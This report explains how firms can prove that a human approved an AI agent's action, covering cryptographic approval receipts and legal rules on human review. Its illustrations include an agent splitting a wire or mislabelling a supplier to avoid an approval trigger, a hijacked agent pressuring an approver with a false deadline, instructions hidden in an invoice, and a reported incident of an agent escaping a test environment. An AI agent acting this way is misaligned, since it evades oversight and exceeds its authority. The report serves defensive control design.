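# Verifiable audit records showing that a human approved an AI agent's action

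## What a record of human approval has to prove

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or changing a customer's account. Some laws and many company policies require a person to approve certain actions before the agent takes them. Companies usually enforce this with an approval gate, a point in the software where the action must wait until somebody approves or refuses it. The gate produces an approval record, the stored evidence of who approved which action, when and under which policy. An auditor or regulator who checks months later whether the approval happened may have little other evidence.

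Auditors were checking for approvals long before AI agents existed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing public companies in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, describes inspecting records "for evidence of authorization" as an ordinary way to test a company's controls. How much such an inspection proves depends on what the record contains and who could have written it.

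### A $240,000 wire

Suppose a company's accounting agent asks to wire $240,000 to a supplier the company has never paid. Company policy requires the controller, the manager responsible for the accounts, to approve any first payment of more than $100,000 to a supplier. The controller is J. Chen. The money goes out, and the approval system logs "approved by J. Chen, 17:24".

The agent proposed the wire. Chen is the approver, the named person with authority to approve or refuse it. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, here the company itself, and it usually keeps the approval records too. An auditor examines those records afterwards, on the company's behalf or from outside. A regulator is a public authority that can demand the records and penalise the company if it broke a rule. Neither the auditor nor the regulator was present at 17:24, so they rely on what the operator hands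 over and whatever they can get elsewhere, such as the bank's own list of wires.

"Chen approved the wire" sounds like one fact, but an auditor may need to test six claims:

1. Company policy required an approval for this wire.
2. Chen personally gave it.
3. It covered this exact wire, with this amount and this receiving account.
4. Chen gave it before the money left.
5. Nobody has altered the record since, and no records are missing from the set.
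6. Chen's review was informed, meaning that Chen had the relevant facts, considered them and was free to refuse.

The log line doesn't show which rule applied. This matters mainly for wires with no approval line, because the auditor can't call an approval missing without knowing that policy required one that day. Policies change, so a useful record includes the version in force. The agent may also supply the facts that determine whether the rule applies. If it files the supplier as an existing one, or splits the invoice into three wires of $80,000, the payment goes through without approval and the log shows nothing wrong.

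In a log, "J. Chen" is the name of a user account, and the entry shows that the software attributed a click to that account. An assistant who knows Chen's password could produce the same entry, and so could an AI agent working in a browser where Chen was still logged in. A database administrator could type it in without any click. The auditor also can't tell from the entry whether Chen was still the controller that day.

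The line also lacks an amount and an account number. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, a proposed design for tying approvals to agents' actions, point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" leaves open which item she approved, under which policy version and at which point in the workflow. Adding a request number helps less than one might hope. The request is itself a row in a database, and somebody can change the account number in that row after Chen has clicked. Payment fraud often works in just this way, inside a legitimate session. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, gives the example of a compromised email account that leads to a change in a payee's bank details, which controls at the login stage cannot detect. (Schrock's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that standardises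 internet protocols. It has no official standing, and Schrock's company develops the record format it proposes.)

The 17:24 comes from some computer's clock, and the line does not include the time the bank sent the money. To put the two events in order, the auditor needs both times and a reason to trust both clocks. Between November 2016 and May 2018, a number of Deloitte's auditors in Ontario changed the date and time settings on their computers to get round controls in the firm's audit software and backdate their sign-offs. CPA Ontario (2023), the province's accounting regulator, counted over 930 backdated working papers in at least 39 audits, and Deloitte paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs. According to CPAB (2021), Canada's audit regulator, staff in the firm's national office had considered telling auditors not to change their clocks, but decided against it because they understood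 that such changes "could not be systematically prevented or detected".

To establish that the records are intact, an auditor has to check that nobody has edited them and that none are missing. An ordinary database leaves no trace of an edit unless someone has set it up to. The records are complete if every action needing approval appears in the set examined. No single record can show this, however well protected it is, because embarrassing ones may have been left out. The set should also include refusals. If Chen refused the wire transfer at 17:10 and the agent kept asking until Chen gave in, an auditor who sees only the approval will misunderstand what happened.

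The line is weakest as evidence that the review was informed. Auditors found the same problem with human paperwork. CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013), a notice from the Center for Audit Quality to its member audit firms, summarises PCAOB staff guidance on controls that rely on a manager's review. It warns that verifying that somebody signed off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". The auditor should look instead for the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate anything out of line, and the conclusions they reached. For the wire, that might mean a note that Chen compared the bank details with the signed contract, or rang the supplier on a known number.

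A reviewer can also examine a request carefully and still misread it. In August 2020 Citibank had to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of its client Revlon. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's software could handle the transaction only if staff entered it as a full repayment of the loans and routed the principal to an internal account. A correct entry therefore looked like a full repayment, and anyone checking it had to know which settings would keep the principal inside the bank. Mistakenly paying out the principal would have cost Citibank $500 million if a 2021 court ruling had stood. A log line can't show whether an approver understood such settings, but review times and test cases, covered in later sections, might.

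### Why the operator's own log is weak evidence

Most of these gaps would matter less if a neutral party kept the log, but the party under examination usually keeps it. Schrock writes that a human approval, where one exists at all, is typically a click in a workflow tool, stored in a database that the approval system's operator can change. In an earlier version of the draft, Schrock wrote that auditors and regulators must trust logs "produced by the party whose conduct is under examination".

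Schrock has a product to promote, but audit rules support the same conclusion. Under PCAOB's AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. An auditor who relies on information the company produced should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them. Asking staff what happened is not enough by itself to conclude that a control works, so Chen saying "yes, I approved that one" doesn't make a doubtful log reliable. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality either, so ten thousand lines from a database that the operator can edit have the same weakness as one.

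The operator's log still has some value as evidence. Under the same standard, company records count as more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. An auditor has good reason to give the log more weight after finding that only two administrators can write to it and that a separate team reviews what they do. Most operators are presumably not forging approvals, but an honest operator and a dishonest one can hand over identical logs, so an honest operator that comes under suspicion can't clear itself with the log alone.

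Outside evidence is easy to find for some of the claims. The bank has a record of when it sent the $240,000 and to which account, and it has no obvious reason to protect Chen. An auditor who starts from the bank's list of wires and looks for the matching approvals will notice a wire that has none, which they would miss if they started from the approval log.

### Hashes, keys and digital signatures

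Three tools from cryptography let an outsider check some of the claims without taking the operator's word for them.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the input gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two inputs with the same hash is beyond any practical amount of computing. The hash of an action's exact details is an action hash. If the approval record contains the action hash of the wire Chen approved, an auditor can compute the hash of the wire that actually ran and compare the two. They will differ if anybody changed the amount or the account number in between. (They will also differ over a stray space, so both sides have to write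 the details out in an agreed form.)

A hash alone doesn't stop the keeper of the log from changing the account number, computing a new hash and overwriting the old one. Stopping that requires a value the keeper can't compute, such as a digital signature made with someone else's private key. A private key is one of a pair of mathematically linked numbers. Its owner keeps it secret but can give the other number, the public key, to anyone, because working back from the public key to the private one should be infeasible. The owner's device computes the signature from the private key and the message or its hash. Anyone with the public key can then test the signature against the message. The test fails if the message has changed at all or if a different private key produced the signature.

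The result is useful to an outsider because signing and checking use separate keys. Some logs rely on a single secret that both creates and checks the protective codes. Anyone who can check such a log can also forge it, and Schrock objects that its keeper "can rewrite its own history undetectably". With a key pair, the auditor can check Chen's signature but cannot make one. Neither can the company, as long as Chen's private key is kept on Chen's own phone or security key. If the company's server holds the key and signs whenever someone clicks under Chen's account, the signature proves little more than the old log line did.

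A valid signature shows only that some holder of the private key, or some software with access to it, signed this exact data. That is strong evidence on whether the approval matches the wire and whether anyone has edited the record. The signature is evidence that Chen was the approver only as far as someone reliable vouches that the key belongs to Chen. An operator that alone decides which keys are valid could register one of its own under Chen's name. The signer's machine supplies the signed time, so Deloitte's backdaters could easily have signed their false dates. A signature also doesn't show what was on the screen. Schrock says the "gravest risk" in the proposed format is that an approver might sign one action while believing it to be another.

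### Reporting an approval and enforcing it

A record of approval can be authentic even if the approval had no effect on what happened. Whether it had an effect depends on who holds the power to act. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe how this has shifted in software development. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a shared codebase typically also held the login that put it into effect, so approving and acting went together. Now the agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change somewhere else, and the change can go through without approval. Similarly, if the accounting agent holds the company's bank credentials, Chen's click only adds a line to the log. A bug could make the agent skip the approval step, and so could an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice.

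To enforce these requirements, the operator takes the bank credentials away from the agent and gives them to a separate program, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an adapter. The agent can request a wire from the adapter but cannot send one itself. Before sending the wire, the adapter checks the approval record to confirm that the approval came from the right type of gate for this action, that the decision was made under the policy version in force when the transaction began, and that the wire's hash matches the hash of the approved one. If the system is reusing an earlier approval for an identical case, the adapter also requires a new record showing why the reuse is valid. If any check fails, the adapter does not send the wire.

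This design has had only limited testing so far. The program that checks whether a workflow contains the right gates made no errors on 999 synthetic workflows, some with deliberate faults, but the test did not cover whether anyone could bypass the adapter in a real company. The design also assumes that the adapter and the record store can be trusted. Employees who control the adapter's code could release a wire transfer without any approval.

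How much enforcement an operator can claim therefore depends on where the check sits, and Schrock distinguishes three arrangements:

| Where the check happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| In the system that carries out the action, such as a payment switch | Nobody can bypass it without controlling that system |
| In a layer between the agent and the credentials | The agent's errors and manipulation of the agent by outsiders, but not an operator who can change the code |
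| Nowhere; the action runs regardless and the record serves only for audit | Nothing |

Chen's signature could look the same under all three arrangements, so an auditor has to examine how the company set up the system as well as its records. The draft requires implementers to declare the arrangement in each record, though Schrock acknowledges that the reference software does not yet do so. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), a separate proposal, also puts the check at the protected system. When an agent requests a sensitive operation, that system can require authorization for that one transaction, and an authorization server then obtains any approval needed, from a human if necessary.

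An auditor can infer more when the system enforces approvals than when it only logs them. If the adapter is the only route to the bank and blocks any payment without a valid approval, Chen's approval came before the payment, whatever the clocks read. A wire on the bank's list with no valid approval means somebody bypassed the approval check. If the system only logs approvals, a missing one might mean that somebody skipped the approval or that the log entry failed to save, and the auditor would have to find out which.

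## What laws require firms to record about human review

Laws that call for human review mostly describe the reviewer. They set out what the person must know and what power the person must have, and usually leave the firm to work out how to prove afterwards that any review took place. A few require a record that names the reviewer, but even those don't ask for a signature tied to the exact action. (Whether a click counts as a signature at all is a matter for electronic-signature statutes and, for US drug and medical device records, a regulation called 21 CFR Part 11.)

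J. Chen's $240,000 wire falls outside most of these laws, which protect people from machine-made decisions about matters such as their jobs, credit or health. If the company is listed in the United States, the Securities Exchange Act requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A general policy can satisfy that wording, so Chen had to approve this particular wire only because the company's own policy required it. An auditor of a payment agent will probably spend more time on such policies than on any AI law. AI laws matter more for an agent that screens job applicants.

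### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed logging rules for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit, education and policing. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A company running an agent it bought from a software vendor is normally a deployer.

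The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The technical standards were late, and the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, explains that firms would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, which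 deal with logs and human oversight.

*Article 12*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. A cautious provider will therefore log an approver's refusals, since a run of them is a good sign that something is wrong with the system. But the general rule doesn't mention approvals or refusals, and a provider could read it as covering only what the software does.

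Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a watch list, has a stricter rule. The system must be able to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which input produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

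These logs are the closest thing in the Act to an approval record, because an inspector can look up a match, find the two names and question both people. The required entries don't show whether the two worked separately, what they compared, or whether one of them initially disagreed. EU or national lawmakers can also lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Article 12 refers to that rule to specify whom the log must name, so it is unclear who must be named where the rule has been lifted.

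Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who search recorded footage for a suspect must also request authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or another authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must document each use in the police file and, on request, show that record to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and the data protection authority, leaving out sensitive operational data. The authorising body may hold its own copy of the decision, which an inspector could compare with the police file.

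For other high-risk systems, the Act focuses on whether people can oversee the system. Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider could show all of this with a user manual and a demonstration of the interface, without any record of an approval. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Training certificates and a written delegation of authority would help prove that the deployer did this, but they wouldn't show that the trained person looked at any particular case.

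In practice, some firms point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article describes adequate evidence as a named reviewer with decision authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This list is advice and does not appear in the Act. The Commission may provide more detail, because the European Union has extended the guidelines the Commission must write to cover Article 26.

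The 2026 amendments also softened a general duty on staff training. Firms must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 separately requires competent overseers, so a deployer couldn't use the softer rule to excuse an approver who didn't understand the system.

### Six months of logs

Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, sets this duty for providers, and Article 26 sets it for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

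Six months of records is too little for an audit of a full year. An auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year could find that the firm had deleted everything from before July. The firm would be in breach only if the system's purpose called for a longer period, and the Act gives no figure for that.

The duty also covers only logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. Many firms collect approvals in a separate ticketing or messaging tool, and those approvals may not be part of the system's logs. A firm could then keep six months of the agent's activity logs, lose the approvals, and still meet the retention rule. A firm that wants to prove later that its reviews took place has to set its own retention period for the approvals and link them to the agent's logs.

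Which authority can inspect the logs depends partly on who built the system. National authorities enforce most of the Act. Providers must give them access to the logs on a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with them. However, the European Union has given the Commission's AI Office sole authority over providers whose AI system runs on their own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. They can also order a company to retain data, which would stop routine deletion once an inquiry had started. These powers apply to a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group, so a recruitment agency using another company's agent would normally deal with its national authority.

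### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". In data protection law, however, the strictest rules apply to decisions made without real human involvement, so a firm benefits from showing that a person took part. Regulators have had to define what counts as real involvement.

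Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right applies only to decisions that have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a loan. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities warned firms not to fabricate human involvement. They said the review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

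Those guidelines also say that the firm should record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, a document analysing the risks of a planned use of personal data. That record describes the process as designed, so it doesn't show what happened when a particular loan officer considered a particular applicant. However, the GDPR requires firms to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a firm that relies on human review needs some evidence of it. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank clerk's name on the refusal letter may therefore be weak evidence of human review, and the file needs to show what else the clerk considered.

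The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The Act doesn't require firms to record each review. But under the regulator's guidance on AI, if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. Courts have also examined reviews that took too little time.

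California has the most concrete wording on human review. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules apply to a business that uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement, and they list what a human reviewer has to do. The table compares these tests with the AI Act's requirements for overseers.

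| Rule | Competence | Authority | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Competent to change the decision | Can change the decision | Considers all the relevant data |
| UK 2025 Act, with the regulator's AI guidance | Can weigh and interpret the recommendation | Can go against the recommendation | Considers all available input data and other relevant factors |
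| California privacy rules | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision based on their own analysis | Reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Has the necessary competence and training | Has the necessary authority and can override the system | Understands the system's limits and can interpret its output |

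California's version requires the person to "review and analyze" the output. Personnel files can show that a reviewer had the competence and authority to do this, but not that the reviewer did it, and the rules don't require a record of the analysis. A business that has to carry out a risk assessment must keep it for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing it, whichever is later, and the state's privacy agency or attorney general can demand a report on it. But a business whose reviewers meet the test isn't using automated decision-making technology as the rules define it. Using the system therefore doesn't by itself trigger the assessment, and the firms with the strongest claim to human review may have the fewest records of it unless they choose to keep their own.

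California employment rules in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This includes data reflecting the employment decisions, so an employer might still be able to show that a manager hired someone the system had ranked low.

Overrides are useful evidence because they show that a reviewer had the power to disagree and used it. The law firm DLA Piper advises clients to record and analyse them. It also thinks the AI Act and data protection law are converging on the same practical expectations. That is broadly true of the qualities they require in a reviewer, but the legal consequences of falling short are still quite different. Under the AI Act, a company that falls short has breached an oversight duty. Under the GDPR, a decision the company called human can count as automated, and may have been unlawful from the start.

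### A clinician's own judgement

California law goes further for health insurance. Under section 1367.01 of the state's Health and Safety Code, as amended effective January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

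Suppose an insurer's agent reads a surgeon's request for a spinal operation, compares it with the policy and drafts a refusal. A doctor who clicks "approve" after reading only the agent's summary has arguably not done what the section requires, even if the system reliably authenticated the click. To show compliance, the insurer would want evidence that the doctor opened the patient's history, and perhaps a few sentences of clinical reasoning in the doctor's own words. But the agent could draft those sentences too, so they are weaker evidence than they were when doctors had to write them.

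The section does create one useful record outside the insurer. A written refusal to the treating provider must include the name and telephone number of the health professional responsible, so the surgeon can call that person and ask why. If the insurer later changed the name in its own database, the letter in the surgeon's files would contradict it. The letter doesn't prove that the named doctor made the decision, but the surgeon has a strong reason to check. The state's Department of Managed Health Care can also inspect an insurer's software for compliance.

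### Official guidance on agents

These laws were mostly written for systems that score or recommend. One might expect guidance written for agents to address approvals more directly.

 It does say more about when an agent should stop and ask. Proof of the answer gets much less attention.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, such as before permanently deleting data or taking other irreversible actions. It also recommends approval requests that are easy to understand, training for approvers, and regular audits of whether the oversight works. It doesn't prescribe a signature or a format for the approval record.

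In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on AI agents' identity and authorization. The centre asked for public comment on how to make logs of agents' actions tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorization. The paper does not set a standard for auditors to apply.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally but cannot bind firms. It consulted on 12 "sound practices" for AI in June 2026, as Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) reported, and issued the final version in October. The FSB says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog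 calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). An auditor can use these triggers to decide which actions needed approval, but they don't specify what evidence of that approval the firm should keep.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop where participants listed human review and "accountability and auditable documentation of decisions" as ways to make generative AI explainable and transparent. The minutes reflect the views of the consortium's members and don't set a standard for the documentation.

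Investors and regulators may ask firms about human review before any standard for recording it exists. In *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, Coney, who runs a consultancy, argues that when they ask how a firm reached a decision, they want to know whether a named person was responsible for it and whether a record exists. Coney recommends a register of which agents can make decisions and who approves their output. Such a register would help an auditor establish that Chen was the right approver for the wire, but the auditor would still need separate evidence that Chen approved it.

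### Supervisors' doubts about human review

Some financial supervisors doubt that firms should rely so heavily on a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that existing control concepts were under strain as agents moved into core processes. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. On that view, somebody at the firm should be accountable for the whole process, including outputs that nobody reviewed.

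Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed this theme at a central bankers' forum in June. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, discussed how agents are changing cyber risk, markets and payments. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying it is "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person check everything an agent does. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each needs two minutes of review, the reviews take almost 67 hours of work a day. If a firm assigns one person to the job, its records will show 2,000 approvals a day for actions that person barely reviewed.

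The case for keeping the requirement is strongest where an action is hard to undo. Holding an executive accountable after a fraudulent wire transfer doesn't bring the money back, whereas requiring approval beforehand gives someone a chance to stop the transfer. Accountability for the whole process also depends on evidence about individual actions, because an executive who never sees any of them has little basis for vouching for the process.

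The FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents in October, five months after the doubts appeared in print. CFi.CN's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, links regulators' growing concern to incidents including one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The FSB called for stricter human oversight of high-risk uses. It also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms think of AI as a "synthetic employee", warning that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways. This is a fair argument for approval gates, because a manager can't assume that an agent will notice what a human colleague would have questioned.

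Breeden objected to human review of every action, and the FSB wants review at chosen triggers. A firm could satisfy both by asking for fewer approvals and giving reviewers more time for each. Because the triggers would then determine which actions a human reviews, an auditor would need to see who set them, when they changed, and whether the agent could avoid them by splitting a payment or mislabelling a supplier.

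The binding rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Who must review | What the firm must record | For how long | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | People with the necessary competence, training and authority | Automatic event logs; the Act doesn't name approvals | At least six months | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
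| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification (from December 2027) | Two such people separately, unless an exemption applies | Times of use, database, matching input and the verifiers' identities | At least six months | As above; also data protection authorities for police searches of recorded footage |
| GDPR Article 22 | Someone with authority and competence to change the decision | Under the guidelines, the degree and stage of human involvement | No fixed period | Data protection authorities |
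| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone with meaningful involvement in the decision | No set record of each review, but the firm must be able to demonstrate compliance | No fixed period | The UK data protection regulator |
| California privacy rules | Someone who can interpret the output, analyses it and can change the decision | No set record of each review; a risk assessment where the rules require one | Risk assessment: five years, or as long as processing continues if later | The state privacy agency and attorney general |
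| California medical-necessity law | A licensed physician or other competent licensed health professional | Reasons for a refusal, and the responsible professional's name and telephone number in the notice to the provider | Section 1367.01 sets no period | The Department of Managed Health Care |

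## How a signed approval is made and checked

A company that wants a signature tied to the exact action will probably have to add it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) reviewed ten agent runtimes (the software that runs agents) and found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify.

Schrock's draft on authorization receipts describes the whole process, from the agent's request to a receipt that an auditor can check without contacting the operator. Schrock has marked it for the standards track, but it is still an individual draft that no working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has adopted. Version 12, dated 16 August 2026, expires on 17 February 2027. It makes narrower claims than the July version, and some of the changes affect what an auditor can conclude.

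### From the agent's request to Chen's signature

At 17:21 the accounting agent asks to wire the $240,000. Software writes the request as an action object, a short structured text listing the type of action, the system and wire number, the amount, the currency, the receiving account, the agent's identifier, the applicable policy and the time. It then standardizes the text with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which puts the fields in a fixed order and removes optional spaces. Any two computers that start from the same details therefore produce identical text and the same action hash.

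The company may not want the supplier's account number in a record that auditors and business partners will pass around for years. Schrock lets the software replace the number with a salted hash, which is a hash of the number combined with random data. Without the random data, somebody could hash every possible account number until one matched. The payment system needs the random data to confirm that it is paying the right account, and an auditor needs it to compare the receipt with the bank's list of wires.

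The standard form also has to rule out ambiguous requests. If a request contains two fields named "amount", one program might read $240 and another $240,000 from the same signed text. Software that follows the draft must reject duplicate fields, malformed characters, numbers with decimals and very large numbers. The draft's example writes the amount as text, which avoids the restriction on decimals.

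The action hash identifies the wire, but Chen signs something larger. The authorization context combines the hash with the conditions of the approval. For this wire, its main fields might look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | 9f2c… | Ties the approval to this amount and account |
| Policy name and hash | First payments over $100,000, version 12 | Shows which version of the policy applied |
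| Approver | J. Chen, controller | Names the person whose key must sign |
| Audience | The company's payment system | Stops anyone presenting the approval to another system |
| Expiry time | 17:36 | Stops anyone holding the approval back for later |
| One-time number | A random number of at least 128 bits | Stops anyone passing off an old signature as a new one |
| Attempt number | Another random number, from a source the payment system trusts | Lets the payment system mark the approval as used |

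The policy hash works the same way as the action hash. A signature made under version 12 of the policy fails a check against version 13, even if the policy's name hasn't changed. An auditor who obtains the text of version 12 can hash it and confirm that the result matches the policy hash in Chen's approval.

The attempt number matters most when a policy requires two approvers. Suppose Chen signs but the finance director refuses. The agent tries again, and this time the director signs and Chen refuses. Somebody could combine the two genuine signatures to make it appear that both approved the wire, although they never approved the same attempt. Each signature contains its attempt number, so the payment system will detect the mismatch. The software that collects the approvals must not choose the attempt number.

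The context can also include the agent's reason for asking. The agent picks one of six categories, such as an irreversible action or an unfamiliar counterparty, and may add up to 280 characters of explanation. Chen's signature covers the explanation, so an auditor can later see how the agent presented the request. However, a hijacked agent could use the explanation to pressure Chen, for example by writing that the supplier will cancel the order at 17:30. Schrock therefore requires the signing app to display the explanation as plain text, label it as the agent's unverified claim, and keep it separate from the wire details.

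Chen's phone now displays the wire and asks for a fingerprint. The phone signs using WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. When someone logs in with a passkey, the website sends a random value, called a challenge, and the device signs it. Here the challenge is the hash of the authorization context, so the signature covers this wire and these conditions. The signed response also contains a flag indicating that the device carried out user verification, a local check by fingerprint, face or PIN. Chen's phone signs at 17:24:40, well within the time limit.

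How much a valid signature proves about Chen depends on who holds the private key. Schrock sorts keys into three classes. A Class A key is created in a phone, computer or separate security key and stays there, and the device must verify its user before each signature. Schrock recommends this class. A Class B key belongs to software on Chen's own computer or phone, for when WebAuthn isn't practical. It gives weaker assurance because malware on the computer might be able to use the key. With a Class C key, the operator signs on Chen's behalf after Chen logs in. This class exists only to describe older systems, and an auditor should treat such a signature as the operator's statement that Chen approved.

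A company that uses Class A keys can claim that the operator cannot forge Chen's signature. But the operator may still be able to obtain an approval Chen never meant to give, depending on who enrols the approvers' keys and who controls the screen.

Chen can also refuse, and the phone signs the refusal in the same way. A refusal permanently ends that attempt, so the agent has to open a new one to ask again. If Chen refused at 17:10 and approved at 17:24, an auditor holding both signatures can ask what changed in those 14 minutes. However, the receipt in the draft records only an approval that the payment system then used, so the auditor should ask separately where the operator keeps signed refusals. The operator has little reason to volunteer them.

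### Using the approval once

The signed approval goes to the payment system in a bundle with the action object and evidence about Chen's key. Schrock lists eleven checks to run before the money moves, and several work only at that moment. The payment system compares the expiry time with its own clock and confirms that the attempt number is the one registered for this request. It uses the current policy to determine who should have approved the wire, because the bundle might contain a valid signature from an employee with no authority over wires. It also evaluates the policy again, so the approval no longer counts if the company adopted version 13 ten seconds after Chen signed.

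The checks end in one of three results: satisfied, refuse or indeterminate. "Indeterminate" means that the system couldn't complete a check, perhaps because it couldn't reach the list of revoked keys. The system must not treat this as a pass, so an outage will delay the wire. "Satisfied" means only that the evidence is in order. The payment system, or a separate authorization server, still decides whether to allow the payment.

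At 17:25:02 the payment system accepts the approval and marks it as used. It has to check and update the approval's status in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies arrived at the same instant, the system could accept both before marking the approval as used, and the company would pay twice, for a total of $480,000.

This protection works only among systems that share a record of used approvals. In July, Schrock wrote that an approval could be used at most once "globally", but the current version limits the claim to such systems. If the company runs two payment systems that don't share a record, each might accept the same approval, and neither system's receipt would show the other payment. The audience field helps if the two systems have different identifiers. An auditor can also check the bank's list for two wires with the same details.

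Whether an approval can be used only once also depends on where the company runs the checks. The draft calls the three arrangements compared earlier "verified execution" (in the payment system), "gated middleware" (in a layer in front of the bank credentials) and "evidence only" (nowhere). Under "evidence only", nothing would stop a second wire from going out on the same approval. Schrock forbids companies to advertise a stronger arrangement than the one they run, and describes doing so as the most common overclaim in this field.

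### Checking the receipt afterwards

Once the payment system has accepted the approval, the software assembles a receipt. This contains the action object, the authorization context, Chen's signature, the time of use, evidence that the key is in the company's directory of approvers, and a Merkle proof, which shows that the receipt is in a log. An auditor also needs the log's public key and a trusted copy of either the approvers' keys or the value that summarises the directory. With those, Schrock specifies six steps that work without a network connection:

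1. Recompute the action hash from the action object and compare it with the one in the receipt.
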